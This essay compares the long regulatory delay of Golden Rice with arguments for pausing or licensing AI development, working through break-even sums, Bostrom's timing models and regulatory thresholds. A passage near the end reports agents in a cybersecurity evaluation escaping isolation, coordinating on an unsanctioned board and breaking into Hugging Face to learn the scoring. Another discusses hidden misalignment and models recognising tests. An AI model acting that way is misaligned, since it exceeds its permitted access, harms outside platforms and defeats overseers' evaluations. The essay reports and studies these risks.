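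Approval before release is much closer to what happened to Golden Rice. In *An FDA for AI?*, Carpenter and Ezell define approval regulation as a government licence that depends at least partly on required experiments. PhilRice worked under this arrangement, since it could not get a planting permit without a valid field trial. Markus Anderljung and colleagues, quoted in AI Now Institute's *Why an independent agency and why the FDA*, have suggested licences for deploying frontier AI models (the most capable of their time) and possibly for developing them. Carpenter and Ezell, however, doubt that a simple copy of drug approval would suit such models.

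The Atlanta Journal-Constitution opinion piece *Humanity must adopt AI safeguards before it's too late* (2026) applies the strong version of the precautionary principle, which puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes a risky activity. Its examples include marketing genetic engineering and developing AI. Such a rule could recreate the problem rice breeders had with single insertions of the genes. If every version of a model needed its own expensive tests, developers would have a reason to submit fewer versions.

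Rules for particular uses govern what people do with a general model, not the model itself. Most complaints about these rules concern medicine. The Cato Institute's *AI and Health Care* says that companies may spend millions of dollars and wait years to get a medical AI tool through FDA review, and that many don't try. RealClearHealth's *The FDA's AI Double-Talk* (2026) warns that patients abroad may benefit from clinical AI before Americans do. In *The Hidden Healthcare Cost of AI Overreach*, Taylor expects the cost of complying with state laws to slow medical advances.

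A medical AI tool waiting for FDA approval is in nearly the same position as Golden Rice between 2017 and 2021. The product exists, a regulator has the application, and people could be using it. Golden Rice works best as an argument against AI regulation in cases like this. It is a weaker argument against a pause on training, because the model that might save lives does not exist yet and nobody knows what it would do.

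### How good is the evidence that AI will save lives?

In the free-market paper *Rules for Robots*, Broughel complains that proposals for AI agencies and licences lack an empirical basis. Claims about AI's benefits need an empirical basis too. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) quotes the law professor John McGinnis, who contrasts the "certainty of substantial benefits" from AI with the lack of agreement about existential risk.

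There is strong evidence of AI's diagnostic ability. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (October 2026) describes a study, published in *Science*, in which the company's system MAI-DxO and generalist physicians worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the system was right 83 percent of the time, compared with 36 percent for physicians with reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the scores were 80 and 47 percent.

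Those gaps are large, and a wrong diagnosis can kill, but the study used simulated patients and measured correct diagnoses rather than survival. Estimating lives saved would require much the same inputs as the estimates for the rice: how many people die each year because of a wrong or late diagnosis, how many of them the system would reach, how many would respond to treatment once correctly diagnosed, and how many years a rule would delay the system. Diagnostic accuracy doesn't provide any of these numbers. Golden Rice had an excellent laboratory result in 2005 but didn't get its first planting permit until 16 years later, and regulation was only part of the reason.

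The effect of precaution also depends on the rule. A slow FDA review could keep people from using MAI-DxO, but a pause on training more capable models would not, because MAI-DxO already exists.

Delaying superintelligence could do far more harm than delaying Golden Rice, but there is much less evidence that it would. If superintelligence arrived in 2030 and then prevented 1 percent of the world's roughly 60 million deaths a year, delaying it to 2040 would mean about six million more deaths. Both the date and the percentage are invented, and the total would be 600,000 at 0.1 percent or 60 million at 10 percent. The estimate also assumes no medical gains during the delay, although under the AI Futures Project's plan companies would keep improving their models, so some of the gains would presumably come before 2040. It also leaves out the danger that the delay is meant to reduce. Supporters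 of a halt reply, in If Anyone Builds It's *But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?*, that superintelligence would kill the patients it was supposed to save.

### Other lessons from genetic engineering

People have drawn different lessons for AI from genetically modified crops. The Spectator's *Don’t stifle AI* (2023) says Britain was a leader in genetically modified food until public anxiety led to regulation. The industry then withered in Britain but kept growing abroad. The article describes a commercial loss and does not mention Golden Rice.

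*Genetically Modified Organisms: A Precautionary Tale for AI Governance*, an essay from Stanford, opens by describing genetic modification as a technology that could extend life and reduce poverty, that most scientists consider safe, and that some commentators fear could cause a planet-wide catastrophe. The same description would fit AI. The essay adds that genetic modification was a familiar threat in science fiction, and that policymakers knew the stories. The comparison concerns how governments and the public receive a new technology, so it does not depend on any count of deaths.

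That reception can change quickly, as it did in Europe in the late 1990s. Between 1996 and 1999, opposition to genetically modified organisms rose from 46 to 65 percent in France and from 33 to 51 percent in Britain. Mad cow disease and the cloning of Dolly the sheep had alarmed people, although neither involved modified food. Some governments banned crops that the European Union had approved, supermarkets dropped modified ingredients, and in 1999 the Union in effect stopped approving new modified crops for several years.

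A critic of precaution can fairly call Europe's moratorium on genetically modified crops regulation driven by fear. Campaigners who want AI paused can also treat it as a model, because small, theatrical protests won wide coverage and helped bring about the moratorium even though the crops had caused no disaster. But the European protesters had Green parties in government on their side, and AI protesters had few such allies when they started in 2023. European countries could also restrict crops on their own, whereas a lasting halt to AI development would probably need an international agreement.

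Geneticists have also slowed down by choice. In *Gene editing scientists slowed down for safety*, a report for the American broadcaster NPR, Fountain (2026) asks whether AI leaders could follow their example. Some of those leaders are calling for a slowdown, but none wants to go first.

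## Do the differences between rice and AI defeat the argument?

The harm Golden Rice could do is limited. If it made people ill or spread into other crops, a government could stop the planting, as the Philippine court did in 2024. Removing stray genes from other farmers' seed might take years and might never fully succeed, but those genes make a pigment that people already eat in carrots. By contrast, advanced AI may carry an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of drastic damage to humanity's future that nobody could reverse.

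Some critics of precaution, including Thierer, accept that such cases are special. The remaining questions are whether AI carries such a risk and how much delay the risk would justify.

### How much delay is a lower risk of extinction worth?

Bostrom argued in *Astronomical Waste* (2003) that, for a utilitarian, cutting existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years in colonising space. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a civilisation that starts spreading through them 10 million years late loses at most about 1 percent of its future, while extinction loses all of it. On this view, the deaths caused by an AI pause hardly matter if the pause lowers the risk at all.

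In *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* (2023), Matthew Barnett objects that the argument needs several doubtful assumptions. It assumes that two galaxies full of people are exactly twice as good as one, that the people now alive can be replaced without moral loss, and that a long delay would not make the eventual civilisation any worse. It also assumes a discount rate of about zero, so that a benefit in the far future counts about as much as one today.

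Bostrom's 2026 paper *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* takes the opposite approach and counts only people who are alive now. It compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient, since 170,000 people already die every day. In the simplest model, people have 40 years left on average without superintelligence and about 1,400 with it, because medicine would hold everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old. If the launch has a probability *x* of killing everyone, it raises life expectancy whenever (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is greater than 40, which is true for any risk below about 97 percent. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the limit would fall to 33 percent.

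A second model allows for waiting while safety research brings the risk down. Waiting is worthwhile as long as the risk is higher than

(*m*₀ − *m*₁) / (*m*₀ + *r*),

where *m*₀ is the yearly death rate before superintelligence, *m*₁ is the rate after it, and *r* is the rate at which research lowers the risk. The paper sets *m*₀ at 1 in 40 and *m*₁ at 1 in 1,400. If research cuts the risk by 10 percent a year, the limit is about 19 percent, so a world that started at 20 percent would wait only eight months.

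That death rate is too high for short delays. One in 40 would mean 200 million deaths a year, but the actual number is about 62 million, or 170,000 a day. With the real figure, the limit falls to about 6 percent, and the best delay for the same world is roughly a decade. Even a calculation that ignores future generations can therefore favour a long delay, if the risk starts high and research reduces it.

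Bostrom advises moving quickly towards AI that matches people in every area, then pausing for months or a few years before using it widely. Researchers would learn most during the pause because they could test the actual system. He adds that the analysis does not by itself support any policy, and he writes in his preface to an online version that an overall judgement would have to include factors the paper leaves out.

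In *Full speed ahead!*, Haggstrom thinks the disclaimer does not excuse such large omissions. Many people alive today care about future generations, so a calculation that leaves out their descendants does not capture what they want. He also doubts that an ordinary person would accept even a 1 percent chance of dying in an AI catastrophe for a chance of living to 1,000. He would require the consent of a solid majority of the world's population before anyone took that risk. Golden Rice raised a milder problem of consent, since families could refuse to eat it, although organic farmers had no say over pollen from a neighbour's field.

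### A break-even calculation

A much simpler sum shows what a pause would have to achieve. Counting only present lives, a pause pays for itself if

cut in extinction risk × world population > lives lost to the delay.

Suppose a one-year pause results in 6 million deaths. This invented figure is generous, since it assumes the delayed AI would have prevented a tenth of the world's deaths from its first year. With 8 billion people, the break-even cut is 6 million divided by 8 billion, or 0.075 percentage points.

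| Assumption about a one-year pause | Cut in extinction risk needed to break even |
|---|---|
| It costs 6 million lives | 0.075 percentage points |
| It costs 600,000 lives | 0.0075 points |
| It costs 60 million lives, nearly everyone who dies in a year | 0.75 points |
| It costs 6 million lives and adds 0.05 points of risk of its own | 0.125 points |

A pause could also add risk. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* mentions that work might move to less cooperative countries or into secret military programmes. Chips and algorithms might also keep improving during the pause, so that AI would advance in a sudden jump when it ended. If a pause adds more risk than it removes, no number of lives saved by waiting can make up for it.

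For Golden Rice, the left side of the inequality is practically zero, and any delay loses lives. For AI, the required cut in risk is so small that someone who takes extinction seriously will easily believe in it, but it is also too small to measure. The argument from Golden Rice therefore fails against a pause that lowers the risk, but it still holds against one that only postpones the same danger by a year.

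### Opponents of modified crops also warned of ruin

The obvious reply is that people have said the same about genetically modified crops. In *The Precautionary Principle* (2014), Nassim Nicholas Taleb and colleagues argued that these crops threaten irreversible global harm because they spread through connected ecosystems. They would therefore ban the crops whatever the expected benefits, but leave nuclear power to ordinary risk management because they thought its accidents stay local. They compared using modified crops to fight hunger with playing Russian roulette to escape poverty. The Philippine court also found that Golden Rice might do irreversible harm.

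A warning of ruin therefore can't justify a ban by itself, or it would have justified banning Golden Rice. It also needs a plausible account of how the damage would happen and some evidence that the first steps can occur. Pollen does carry added genes into other plants, but Taleb and his colleagues never showed how the spread of a gene for beta-carotene would cause a global catastrophe. For AI, the proposed account is that people would build systems more capable than themselves and lose control of them.

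The published debate over AI pauses has focused on this worst case and the length of a pause. Other weaknesses in the comparison with rice, including differences in the safety evidence, seem to have received less attention.

The food regulators who cleared Golden Rice examined a fixed product. Its added genes stay the same from one harvest to the next, so a finding from 2018 still applies today.

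The evidence on AI is less settled. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that the company's models are very unlikely to have severe hidden misalignment, meaning a tendency to pursue aims their developers did not intend. It also lists reasons it could be wrong, including that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), researchers at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, assessed this argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the company's models was probably low as of July, but mainly because the models were not capable enough. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

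A critic of pauses can fairly cite the first half of that judgement, since METR did not find that existing models were about to cause a catastrophe. But limited ability stops being reassuring as models improve. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026) considered the danger of AI speeding up AI research. METR again judged the catastrophic risk from the July models to be low, but thought they might already have crossed the early warning threshold.

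The reviewers also had less power than a crop regulator. Jurkovic and colleagues describe their October review as relatively lightweight, and they worked only from Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it made no redactions. The Philippine Bureau of Plant Industry could require field trials from PhilRice and refuse the permit.

Better access would not solve everything. Cotra (2026) points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control. Companies publish scores on alignment tests, but it is hard to tell whether training has only taught the models to do well on those tests.

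We have direct evidence that AI systems can get past the limits set for them. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Those agents seem to have been trying mainly to learn how the evaluation was scored. The attack was far from causing extinction, and better security might have prevented it, but it is evidence for an early step in the sequence that people fear would lead there. Opponents of Golden Rice never had comparable evidence for the harms they feared.

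### What people go without, and for how long

During a pause on training, doctors and patients would keep the AI tools they already had, while farmers in the Philippines had no Golden Rice at all before 2021. The immediate loss from a pause would therefore be smaller than the loss from having no AI.

This difference does not make the loss small in the long run. The cures that Bostrom has in mind depend on models nobody has built, and today's chatbots may replace them no better than vitamin A capsules replaced a better diet. Some slowdowns also affect models that have already been trained. Anthropic has also held back the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve, according to chief executive Dario Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). A finished model that the public cannot use is much more like Golden Rice than an unbuilt one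 is.

In the same announcement, Amodei said that Anthropic had put off the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment. Smaller research continues. The delay will set the field back by less than six weeks. In *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (December 2026), forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Golden Rice took two decades to reach farmers, though only partly because of regulation.

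Short delays can become long ones, however, and this is Barnett's main worry. He separates past moratoriums that ended from those that lasted. Scientists soon lifted their 1974 halt on recombinant DNA research, and the 2014 moratorium on research that makes viruses more dangerous also ended. But a 1958 halt to above-ground nuclear tests became a treaty in 1963, and bans on human cloning show no sign of ending. Germany's 2011 suspension of nuclear power was meant to last three months but became part of a plan to close every plant.

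In 2023, he estimated a 10 to 50 percent chance that legal restrictions with no fixed end date would hold back advanced AI for more than ten years. That range is a personal judgement, and his list of moratoriums is too short to give a reliable rate. His account of how this could happen is more persuasive. If a law pauses AI until somebody proves it safe, the pause may never end, because a system could hide its intentions even from close examination. The Philippine court created the same difficulty by demanding "proof of safety" without defining it.

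Barnett also argues that an indefinite pause would need something like a world government to enforce it, since any country that ignored the pause could become enormously rich. As computing gets cheaper, the enforcers would have to watch more and more people. He is unsure whether a brief pause would do good or harm.

These dangers depend on who imposes the pause. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* raises relatively little concern about a leading company using some of its lead to take extra precautions, since that pause ends when a competitor catches up. Anthropic's six-week pause looks like this kind. An international ban could last far longer because the work could not continue anywhere else. Golden Rice is a much better warning about such a ban, or about any law without a clear test for ending it, than about a company's decision to wait until January.

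### Who would fight the rules?

Golden Rice had famous supporters but little money behind it. Companies would collect no royalties from poor farmers, so none stood to lose much if a regulator took another year. The families who might have benefited were poor, and most had probably never heard of Golden Rice.

AI companies are in a very different position. OpenAI's revenue was running at about $50 billion a year at the end of November 2026, according to Fortune's *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating...* (December 2026). The company reported 1.2 billion weekly users in *DevDay 2026 Recap* (September 2026). It can afford lawyers and lobbyists, and its users would notice if a government took the product away. In this respect, Golden Rice was much more likely to be over-regulated than AI is.

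The Philippines offers some support for this. The court soon lifted its general freeze on modified crops, which the country imports as animal feed, but it kept the ban on Golden Rice.

But wealthy industries can't always prevent restrictive regulation. Barnett points to American nuclear power, where building a new plant is legal but capacity has hardly grown since 1990, partly because regulators could keep tightening the rules. This happened even though electricity companies had a strong lobby. Large AI companies might also accept expensive rules that smaller rivals cannot afford. A hospital or university with a useful medical tool could then end up in PhilRice's position while the biggest developers carried on. The large companies' political strength also creates the opposite danger, that governments will regulate them too little.

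### Between a ban and a free hand

Regulators have options between stopping a technology and allowing it without restriction. Kaivanto (2025), in *The Precautionary Principle and the Innovation Principle*, uses signal detection theory to work out when stopping it makes sense and when allowing it does. A regulator can err by blocking something harmless or by allowing something harmful. Because the evidence is never perfect, making one mistake less often means making the other more often.

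The regulator should step in when the evidence for harm passes a threshold:

threshold = (probability it is harmless ÷ probability it is harmful) × (cost of wrongly blocking it ÷ cost of wrongly allowing it).

The strength of the evidence is also a ratio, the probability of the test results if the product is harmful divided by their probability if it is harmless. Almost any result justifies a ban when the threshold is very low, and almost none does when it is very high. Kaivanto recommends waiting and monitoring when the threshold is between these extremes.

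The two cases come out very differently in an example with invented numbers. Suppose there is a 1 percent chance that Golden Rice is harmful, that wrongly blocking it would lead to 2,000 deaths, and that wrongly allowing it would lead to 10,000. The threshold is 99 × (2,000 / 10,000), or about 20, so the regulator should allow the rice unless the evidence is at least 20 times as likely if the rice is harmful as if it is safe. Now suppose there is a 1 percent chance that a new AI model will kill all 8 billion people, and that a needless one-year pause would lead to 6 million deaths. The threshold is 99 × (6 million / 8 billion), or about 0.07, so the developer should go ahead only if the evidence is at least 13 times as likely if the model is safe as if it is not.

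The AI result assumes that the pause removes all of the danger. If it removes only 1%, the pause saves 80 million lives instead of 8 billion, the threshold rises to about 7, and the advice changes to letting the training continue unless there is fairly strong evidence of danger. People who agree about the risk from AI can therefore disagree about a pause if they expect the time to be used differently.

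Kaivanto's middle option usually takes the form of a regulatory sandbox, a supervised trial with limits on its length and scale. Because the trial is small, a mistake in either direction does less harm, and the regulator learns how much harm each kind of mistake would do. The British medicines regulator opened a sandbox in 2024 for AI software that is itself a medical device. Philippine regulators could have run a similar trial of Golden Rice by allowing it in a few provinces and monitoring the fields and the people eating it. That would also have answered the court's complaint that nobody was monitoring the crop.

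Kaivanto does not think sandboxes suit general-purpose AI models. People can use such a model for almost anything, including things its developer never intended, and copies cross borders easily, so a regulator cannot list the possible harms in advance. The middle ground between a ban and approval also shrinks when the evidence is poor. If tests cannot distinguish a harmful system from a harmless one at all, any threshold below 1 means a ban and any threshold above 1 means approval.

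For the most capable models, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* suggests using repeated safety tests to decide when to launch. In its model, developers test the system again each time research has cut the risk by another fifth, and a system with a 30 percent chance of causing a catastrophe fails the test 30 percent of the time. Such tests can identify a very dangerous system, but they usually cannot distinguish a 10 percent risk from a 20 percent one. Whether the one-year pause in the break-even calculation is worthwhile depends on a much smaller difference in risk, less than a tenth of a percentage point.
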